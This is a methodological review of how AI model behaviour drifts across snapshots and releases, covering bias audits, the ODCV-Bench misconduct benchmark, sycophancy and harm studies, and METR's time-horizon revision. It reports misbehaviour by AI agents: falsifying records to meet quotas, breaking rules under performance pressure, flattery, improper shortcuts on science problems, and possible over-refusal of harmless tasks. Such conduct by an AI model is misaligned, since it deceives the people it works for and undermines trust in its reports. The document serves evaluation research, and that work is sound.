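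Facchini used the five-week repeat to judge how much GPT-4.1 varies over a short period. Its elite premium went from 0.37 to 0.38, and the one-year change was about ten times as large as that. However, one repeat can't show how much the model normally varies, and the five-week change was so small that the ratio could easily be large by chance. Two newer models changed more in those five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year. The premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, the premium was 0.27 in the first half and 0.42 in the second.

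The 2025 record is also incomplete. Facchini's software didn't save the model name returned with each answer, so only the collection code shows that GPT-4.1 was the model tested. The prompt files from both years are byte-for-byte identical, which rules out a change in wording.

Facchini's figures also contain a composition effect. The average elite premium rose from 0.34 standard deviations across the four models tested in 2025 to 0.52 across the six tested in September 2026, although the premium fell in GPT-4.1, the only model tested in both years. The method for splitting an average into stayers, newcomers and leavers attributes −0.10 of this 0.18 rise to GPT-4.1, +0.15 to the five new models, and +0.13 to the departure of the three old ones.

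### What the successors kept

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with a successor from the same developer:

| Original and successor | Elite premium in euros | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 and 2025 versions | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

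Only the two OpenAI models were tested on the same day. The models in the other comparisons were tested a year apart, and the provider could also have changed its serving software in that time, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. The direction of change can also depend on the scale. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the newer model's investments varied much less.

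Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained significant after correction for all the effects tested across the four pairs. The newer model favoured elite founders mostly by funding them more often than others. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders shrank from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros. A tester who looked only at funded founders would have concluded that the bias had become smaller.

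The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In the test with six pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the bias is a persistent property of this class of models, whereas an audit of a single model goes out of date. But the preference for French names in GPT-4.1 lasted less than a year. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present in every model, so its persistence is weak evidence that other biases will last.

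### Notice periods shorter than an audit's life

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of an automated hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini examined whether providers promise to keep a model available, or to announce changes, for that long. The analysis covers 43 passages from the documents of five developers and Together AI.

Stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none at Google to six months at OpenAI and Mistral. Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, Mistral's 2024 model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and in both the companies gave three months instead of six. OpenAI didn't say whether its exception for safety and compliance applied.

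None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will remain stable or that the provider will announce changes to it. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, for example, is in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Facchini was the only person who coded the passages, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms.

### A GPT-4o result that vanished in a month

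Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a much more dramatic change. An AI agent answered questions in one of 11 styles, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one in a fixed style, and the agent then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how far training on text tasks altered the style preferences that the agent later learned on visual tasks:

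γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

Here w_V is the list of style weights after training on visual tasks alone, and w_TV is the list after training on text tasks first. In eight runs in May 2026, γ averaged 1.18 and never fell below 0.74. In June, γ was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same experiment. Liu requested the same dated snapshot both months and writes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

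The exact zeros suggest another explanation, which is that the weights never moved, perhaps because GPT-4o's verdicts didn't arrive and the software skipped those comparisons. The agent chooses styles at random and adjusts their weights after each comparison, so two separate training runs should end with slightly different weights whatever GPT-4o prefers. In a separate check, Liu discarded GPT-4o's results as a data artefact when both the accuracy and the measure of style preference came out as zero.

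Liu's later results also count against an update. On June 27, Liu requested the snapshot through a different service and the effect returned, averaging 1.25 over five runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot in early June, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks. Liu never clearly establishes that any of the results, zero or non-zero, came directly from OpenAI. The paper describes one successful repeat as an official API replication but says elsewhere that nobody attempted one. A fault at the first intermediary, or in Liu's own software, fits the evidence better than an update by OpenAI.

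The May and June results differ by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001), but the statistical test does not identify the cause. The raw verdicts from June would show whether GPT-4o had changed its preferences or returned no usable answer.

### A fixed Claude snapshot that changed on one measure

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found a subtler change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose name refers to a fixed snapshot. Huang asked models about moral dilemmas in opposite ways, such as whether they approved of or opposed an action, and varied whether "yes" or "no" appeared first. A consistent model would give matching judgments every time.

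With reasoning switched off, the effect of the order of the options fell from 0.176 in June 2026 to 0.091 in August, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The effect of reversing the question was 0.273 in both months. An average of the two effects would have fallen by 19%, hiding that only one of them had changed. During the same period, the model began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet.

The halving is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, although the drop was 41% to 48% in two larger comparisons. Huang couldn't identify the cause. Anthropic's policy is to keep the weights fixed, so the most likely explanation is a change in the serving software, but no one can confirm that from the answers alone.

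### Political judgments collected twice a day

Two measurements months apart can miss a change that comes and goes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) therefore ran the same two prompts through five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, starting on September 13, 2026. The chatbots scored 40 actions by recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces, where users can't choose a fixed model snapshot.

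Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per presidential action. The average difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between runs on consecutive days. Vasilyev suspects that most of this increase came from the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs within a day. The design can't separate the effect of the order from that of a day's passing. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by at most another 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's.

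Three larger shifts stood out from this background:

- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual (the date at which its training data end). On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested.
- Mistral's scores for presidential actions fell in average size from 3.20 to 2.50 when it moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on September 27. Its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5.
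- On five days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave more neutral scores. At its highest effort setting, 14% of its scores for presidential actions were zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release.

The evidence for the Sonnet shift is fairly strong because Vasilyev identified the days by the reported cutoff, not by the judgments. For Opus, Vasilyev picked out the unusual days after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the contrast. But comparing all days before the release with all days from it onwards still gave a significant difference on 11 of 12 measures.

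The size of the Opus shift also depends on which dates are compared. The average size of its scores at the highest effort setting was 1.97 on the unusual days, 2.89 on the other early days and 2.86 after the release. A tester who compared September 16 with October 10 would probably have found a large change, while one who started on September 14 would probably have found none.

### Telling drift from chance

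Kaplan proposes a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears shows how much the result varies by chance. A tester can attribute a later change to something other than chance only if it is larger than this difference.

A null test has to use the same measure as the main comparison, because a model's average can be stable even when its individual answers are not. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. But GPT-5.6 Luna's average stance on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001, because its changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Huang didn't run this check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model whose order effect halved.

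Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the randomness. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts at that setting and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. The result was 24% for GPT-4o mini through the API and 9% for a small Llama model on a local machine. Nicholson counted any change in wording as a different answer, even if the meaning was the same, and described the Llama model inconsistently, so these figures are only rough.

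The number of questions also limits what a tester can detect. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 independent answers on each occasion, that means 4 cases and then 9. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers. Here it is about 0.36 percentage points, so a rise of 0.5 points could easily be chance. With 5,000 answers on each occasion, the standard error falls to 0.16 points and the same rise would be hard to explain by chance.

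Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one. Two of Kaplan's question sets each contain 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six wordings. If answers to different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, each set's 180 prompts provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. Kaplan therefore uses the question, not the prompt, as the unit of analysis.

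Kaplan also checked whether the test could detect a real change by training two small open-weight models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful. The null test showed no difference, as it should, and the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The change was concentrated in particular traits, such as self-interest, so an overall score would have missed it.

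Outsiders can't retrain a closed model in this way, but they can still run a null test and state the smallest change they could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of "no change" may only mean that the test was too short.

### Telling the model from its software

A change larger than chance may still come from the tester's own software. Huang found that Claude's command-line program by default adds a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools to each question. Huang compared older answers collected through such programs with newer ones collected directly through the API. The share of answers in a readable format differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

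In these comparisons, both the program and the date changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Huang also had answers collected through the same program in June and August. Comparing those answers suggested that most of the program's apparent effect was due to time, but the estimate of the remainder was too imprecise to rule out some effect from the program itself.

A model's behaviour can also change with how much it reasons before answering, even if its weights stay the same. When one of Kaplan's models reasoned first, the harmful training had almost no effect until harmful advice made up 90% of the training data. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as that share grew. A provider that shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore expose a tendency that earlier tests had missed. Huang found that, with the same low reasoning setting requested both times,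 Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning fell from 279 characters in June to zero in August.

Providers acknowledge changing their serving software. According to Facchini's analysis, OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. Saving the model name returned with each answer won't reveal such changes. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose over Facchini's five-week interval, but the returned name stayed the same.

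With an open-weight model, a tester can run a saved copy locally and put the same questions to a version hosted by a company. If only the hosted version's answers change, the cause is probably the host's software or a different set of weights. For a closed model, only the provider can make that comparison. Outsiders can establish that the answers given under a model name have changed, but usually not whether the model itself has.

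## Predecessors and successors on the same test

To check whether new releases behave better than old ones, researchers can pair each model with its successor in the same product line, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. They give both models the same tasks, use the same judge, and compare scores only within pairs. Repeated tests of one model can't provide this comparison.

Suppose company X's model misbehaves in 10% of runs and company Y's in 40%, an average of 25%. A year later Y has left the market, and the tester measures X's new model (14%) and the first model from company Z (20%). The average has fallen to 17%, although X, the only company tested both times, has got worse. A paired comparison uses only X's models and correctly shows a rise of four percentage points.

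This is the fixed-effects method with the product line as the unit instead of the model. Whatever a line's models all share cancels out, and the differences between releases remain.

### Nine product lines under pressure to meet targets

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares models with their predecessors in nine product lines. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an AI agent's performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify records to fill the quota.

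Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only states it, so each tested model has up to 80 runs. Four AI models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as misconduct.

| Predecessor and successor | Misconduct rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
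| Qwen 3-30B, 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 0905, K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M2, M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen 3-Max, 3.6-Max | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

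Misconduct fell in five lines and rose in four, but only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero. The Grok result is clear, while the GPT result is borderline after a correction for nine comparisons. Chance could explain any of the other seven changes.

The average rate across the nine lines rose from 31.5% to 32.8%. Treating the lines as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +10 points for the average change. This is evidence against a large general improvement, but a modest one is still possible.

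The mix of models made little difference here. The study also includes three current models without a tested predecessor (Llama 4 Maverick and two gpt-oss models), which average 27%. Including them would turn the rise of 1.3 points into a fall of 0.1, but both figures are close to zero.

The choice of measure matters more. The average severity score fell in seven of the nine lines, including two where the misconduct rate rose slightly. The falls for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini were larger than chance would readily explain. These successors broke rules about as often as their predecessors or somewhat less often, but their behaviour was less serious on average.

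### Separating safety from inability

An agent may cause no harm simply because it can't do the task. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless version that requires similar work. Each model attempts both versions four times with each harness, the software that gives it tools. A combination of task and harness counts only if the model completes the harmless version all four times, and the model fails it if any of the four risky runs causes harm. Programs check for the harm directly, for example by looking for leaked data, so the benchmark doesn't depend on an AI judge.

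To compare generations, Feng and colleagues kept only combinations that were valid for both models. Between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, harm disappeared from 310 of 812 combinations and appeared in five. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, it disappeared from 227 of 719 and appeared in seven. Including the combinations in which both generations caused harm, the failure rate fell from 86% to 48% for Qwen and from 56% to 25% for Opus. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller, from 67% to 60%. Those two rates cover all of each model's valid combinations, but keeping only the shared ones could change them only slightly because the two sets were almost identical.

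Counting changes in both directions is useful because a better average can hide tasks that the successor does worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined how well models judged whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, it found that Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the results that Llama 3 had judged correctly, although the upgrade was an improvement overall.

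Differences in settings explain little of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. In one harness, Opus 4.6 ran with extended reasoning off and Opus 4.8 with it on, but turning reasoning on for Opus 4.8 lowered the share of harmful runs only from 27% to 23%, and the temperature changed at the same time. In Claude Code, which requested reasoning from both models, the failure rate fell from 53% for Opus 4.6 to 21% for Opus 4.8.

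Matching can itself select tasks. Without it, Qwen's failure rate would have fallen from 87% to 44%, a drop of 44 points instead of 38. Matching made the improvement look smaller because it removed the combinations that counted for only one of the two Qwen models. According to the published counts, the older model caused harm in 107 of its 110 such combinations, and the newer one in 34 of its 165.

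The 110 combinations dropped out because the newer model failed the harmless twin at least once. The benchmark doesn't show whether the model was unable to do the task or refused it. If new models refuse more harmless requests, a matched comparison will leave out the tasks on which they have become too cautious.

The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the improvement, especially for Qwen. When Feng and colleagues built the benchmark, they adjusted tasks to try to make Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the older Qwen generation, cause harm in the risky version, and they kept exceptions only for a documented reason. Tasks that old models handled safely but new ones don't were therefore less likely to be included. Still, this seems unlikely to account for 310 changes in one direction and five in the other.

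### When the judges change

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave two generations of models the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Half the prompts included images. Human raters judged how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had produced it.

| Predecessor and successor | Harmful-response rate | Change in points |
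|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9% → 19% | +10 |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | −7 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | −5 |

Seventeen people rated the first generation of models and twelve rated the second. In the study's statistical model, the standard error is about 0.06 for comparisons of GPT-4o with other first-generation models and about 0.24 for comparisons with second-generation models. The larger error suggests that few raters took part in both rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether the models changed or the raters became more or less strict.

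A change in the raters' strictness would have shifted the ratings of all four model lines in the same direction, so it could explain the two rises or the two falls, but not both. The evidence that GPT and Claude did worse relative to Pixtral and Qwen is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one line. The second group could have re-rated some of the old answers to measure how much strictness had changed.

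The starting rates are also uncertain. The table uses figures from the article's appendix, but the article's main text gives lower rates for GPT-4o (4% to 7%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (below 3%), which would make both rises larger. It also puts Qwen VL Plus at 32% to 36%, which would leave almost no improvement in that model line.

Part of the rise in harmful responses from GPT and Claude may come from both successors refusing less often than their predecessors, since a refusal counts as harmless. GPT's harmful-response rate rose from 9% to 27% for prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% for text-only prompts.

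AI judges can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared older and newer versions of three open-weight judges. Switching versions altered which items ranked in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did. Scores shifted unpredictably, with some newer judges stricter than the ones they replaced and others more lenient. A tester who upgrades the judge along with the tested models therefore can't correct for the change by assuming newer judges are stricter.

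Even with a fixed panel, different judges can end up scoring a model and its predecessor. Li and colleagues excluded each judge's verdicts on its own runs, so three judges scored GPT-5.5, while all four seem to have scored GPT-5.1. Including GPT-5.5's verdicts on itself would have cleared it in three of its 80 runs and reduced the rise from 15 points to 11. The same change would have reduced Grok's rise from 23 points to 19. Excluding self-judgments is sensible, but the tester should then exclude the same judge from the predecessor's scores.

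### Which releases make a pair

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models with 350 prompts that invite flattery, agreement with false claims or approval of bad behaviour. A Gemini model rated the sycophancy of each answer from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

These averages contain a composition effect, even though all the models come from one company. The 2.0 group has Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, the 2.5 group adds the larger Pro model, and the 3.0 group has two versions of Pro but no Flash-Lite. Flash alone scored 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53, so sycophancy still rose and then fell, but the rise was 0.28 instead of 0.40 and the fall was 0.18 instead of 0.35.

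Keough collected 8,830 answers but estimates that they carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, because the same prompts recur across models. A test that treats prompts as the units still shows clear differences between generations. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the tested models. An outside judge from DeepSeek gave scores about half a point lower in all three generations, so there is no sign that the Gemini judge favoured its own. However, Keough's software could switch to another judge and didn't record which one it used.

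Someone who tested only Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 would have found almost no change and missed the rise between them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a similar reversal in Claude Opus, using science problems and an outside judge that stayed the same within each product line. The share of solutions that used improper shortcuts fell from version 4.5 through 4.7, then rose in 4.8. In GPT and Gemini Pro, the share fell with every version tested.

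The choice of companies can also decide the result. Cannavale and colleagues followed GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on a coding benchmark and measured the gap between how often the code works and how often it is also secure. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only open-weight family. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark for 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases in each. GPT was the only family in both studies. The gap narrowed in all five open-weight families, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was as wide as the one reported for Llama. Llama's earlier result therefore seems not to reflect open-weight models in general.

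A successor may also differ from its predecessor in size or purpose. Ford and colleagues paired Pixtral 12B with the larger Pixtral Large, and Qwen VL Plus with a model from a different Qwen line. Such pairs show what changes for a customer who switches between those models, but they don't isolate progress over time.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how much model size matters by testing three generations each of four open-weight lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points between adjacent releases, ignoring direction. The average ranged from 6.4 to 9.4 points when the researchers varied the scoring or left out a benchmark or a line. They estimated that chance alone would produce an average change of about 2.2 points. Three of the eight transitions involved a change in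 model size, but the average for the other five was still 7.7 points.

The gains and declines mostly cancel out. Of the 40 score changes, 19 were declines, and the average change, counting declines as negative, was an improvement of only 2.3 points. An old score is therefore a poor guide to a successor's score, even when the average across many model lines hardly changes.

Some of the score changes may reflect the format of answers. Qwen's truthfulness score dropped from 51% to 25% in one generation. The test cut answers off after 64 tokens, even when the prompt encouraged reasoning first, so a wordier successor could lose points without becoming less truthful. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, so the results are hard to compare with published scores.

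### Different behaviours, different directions

The studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. GPT's misconduct rate rose between versions 5.1 and 5.5 in ODCV-Bench, but its use of shortcuts on science problems fell between 5.1 and 5.4. The two comparisons end at different versions, so GPT-5.5 may behave worse than GPT-5.4. But a model could also become less likely to take shortcuts on a science problem and more likely to break a rule to meet a business target.

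*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared three generations of GPT models on one set of conversations. Newer models were better at recognising users in crisis, but the average score for the safety of their advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Empathy scores did not differ significantly, which counts against the #keep4o campaigners' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. With 70 conversations per model, though, the study could have missed a small decline.

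Results also depend on how much room a test leaves for change. Claude Opus 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 1.3% in ODCV-Bench, so its successor could improve by at most 1.3 points. In the coding benchmark, Opus 4.6 was at 56%, and Opus 4.8 improved on that by 31 points. It would be misleading to treat the two changes as the same kind of progress.

Large samples can make small changes statistically significant. *HelpBench* (2026) tested advice on privacy, safety and security. Scores changed by between −3% and +2% from one version to the next, except for a 16% improvement between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. All the differences were significant (p < 0.001), but most were too small to suggest much progress or decline. ODCV-Bench, by contrast, has only 40 scenarios, so a change of ten points can be indistinguishable from chance.

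Testing more tasks makes the result for each pair more precise but doesn't add product lines. The coding benchmark's hundreds of combinations therefore give strong evidence about three pairs but much weaker evidence about AI models in general.

### Pairs that go missing

Attrition affects predecessor-successor pairs more than single models, because losing either model removes the whole pair. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compares four pairs, out of eight planned, on a measure of how honestly models handle the limits of their knowledge. The other four were dropped because the provider no longer served DeepSeek-V3, the newer models in two Gemini pairs couldn't run with reasoning switched off, which the test required, and GPT-5.5 didn't return answers reliably enough to score.

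In all four remaining pairs the newer model did better, and each difference was larger than chance would readily explain. But four pairs can't establish a general trend at the usual 5% threshold. If improvement and decline were equally likely, the chance that n pairs would all change in the same direction is

p = 2 × (1/2)^n

With four pairs, the p-value is 0.125, the smallest that the study's test could give. Six pairs that all changed in the same direction would give 0.031, and eight would give 0.008.

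With enough product lines, a trend can be statistically significant even if some lines don't follow it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) measured how well models reproduce people's survey answers. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight of ten lines, higher in one and tied in one. Without the tie, the eight-to-one split gives p = 0.04. But no comparison between releases in that part of the study remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

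A tester can avoid losing pairs when models are retired by testing the predecessor while it is still available and saving its answers. Otherwise, the two models' answers may come from different dates, as in three of Facchini's four successor comparisons.

Saved answers don't help when a product line ends, because there is no successor to compare. If developers tend to abandon lines that behave badly, the remaining pairs will make the old models look better behaved than they were, much as looking only at surviving mutual funds makes past returns look better than they were. The estimate of progress could then be too high or too low, depending on how the missing successors would have behaved. A new company's first model also has no predecessor to compare. Li and colleagues left out DeepSeek because of their institution's policy, so an active line can be missing for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

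Customers can't always stay within a product line when a model is retired. Groq recommended an OpenAI model to replace Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so comparisons within product lines would not have paired the two.

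## Capability trends re-estimated on fewer models

Claims about the pace of AI progress need a trend across many releases, because comparing a model with its predecessor only shows what changed in one release. The best-known trend comes from the evaluation group METR, which revised its tasks in January 2026 and re-measured only 14 of 33 models. The revised trend showed faster progress, and METR published enough scores to check whether the missing models or the new tasks caused the difference.

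### How a time horizon works

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

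METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR estimates each model's time horizon separately, so removing one model doesn't change any other model's horizon, but it can change the slope of a trend line drawn through the horizons. On a leaderboard that uses Bradley–Terry ratings, removing a model can also change the other models' ratings.

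Fitting a separate curve to each model can also lower a model's estimated horizon when it succeeds on more short tasks. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirmed with 26 models that giving all models the same slope, β, predicts unseen results better. However, each model's horizon then depends slightly on which other models are in the panel.

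### The January 2026 revision

METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute.

Some of the 19 models that METR didn't re-measure were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. Others were so far behind the best models when they were released that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

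The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR notes that the old and new trends used overlapping but not identical sets of models. The trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### The same seven models under both versions

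METR's main table of changes gives both an old and a new horizon for seven models:

| Model | Release | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March snapshot | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November snapshot | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
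| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

If the horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date in days

A least-squares fit gives a doubling time (1/b) of 174 days with the old scores (b = 0.00575) and 138 days with the new ones (b = 0.00725). Both fits use the same models, yet the fall of 36 days is about the same as METR's. The revised instrument, rather than the loss of models, therefore explains most of the change in the published trend.

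Repeating the fit with other sets of models shows how far this result depends on the choice:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old scores (days) | Doubling time, new scores (days) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own sets since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| The seven matched models | 174 | 138 |
| The seven plus GPT-4o | 166 | 131 |
| The seven without the March 2023 GPT-4 | 152 | 113 |
| The five released in 2025 | 122 | 118 |

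GPT-4o's two scores, about 9 and 5 minutes, come from METR's comparison of the two software systems. Adding them reproduces the published figures almost exactly.

The two GPT-4 snapshots account for about three quarters of the shift, which almost disappears among the five models from 2025. Old models strongly influence the slope because they lie far from the others in time, and they are also the most likely to have been retired. METR ran the March 2023 snapshot on the new tasks, with the old software, before OpenAI deprecated it. Lost models weren't the main cause of this revision's faster trend, but without that snapshot's score, the new doubling time for the matched models would have been 113 days instead of 138.

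The scale probably also exaggerates the change in the GPT-4 snapshots. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. In that range, a small drop in a model's success rate can halve its horizon. Both snapshots fall in that range, so the drop from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for the November snapshot may reflect only a modest change in its results. For the same reason, going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

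### What seven models cannot settle

Seven models give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. Based on their scatter around the fitted line, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is about 111 to 181 days. None of the seven was released between November 2023 and February 2025, so they can't show when progress sped up, if it did. All were strong models when released, so they provide no evidence about the weaker models that METR left out.

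The matched fit can't separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software either. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and some horizons rose while others fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, while o3 went from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, three models scored nearly the same with either software. This suggests the tasks were the main cause of the change, as METR also concludes.

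For GPT-4o, however, the effects of the new software and the new tasks aren't additive. Changing the software cut its horizon from 9.2 to 6 minutes on the old tasks, but only from 6 to 5 on the new ones. The software therefore accounts for about three minutes of the fall if its change is counted first, or one minute if the task change is.

A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic says it didn't train the model on those tasks. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

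METR has published the results of individual runs, so outsiders could match the tasks as well as the models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they aren't independent replications. METR changed 53 of the shared tasks and left 102 unchanged. If the doubling time for the seven models stayed the same on those 102, the changes to the other tasks would be the likely cause of the shift.

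Both sets of scores also contain an error that METR corrected in March 2026. Its fitting method included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even if the correction lowered the horizons of all five 2025 models by 20% and left the GPT-4 snapshots unchanged, the new doubling time would rise only from 138 to 146 days.

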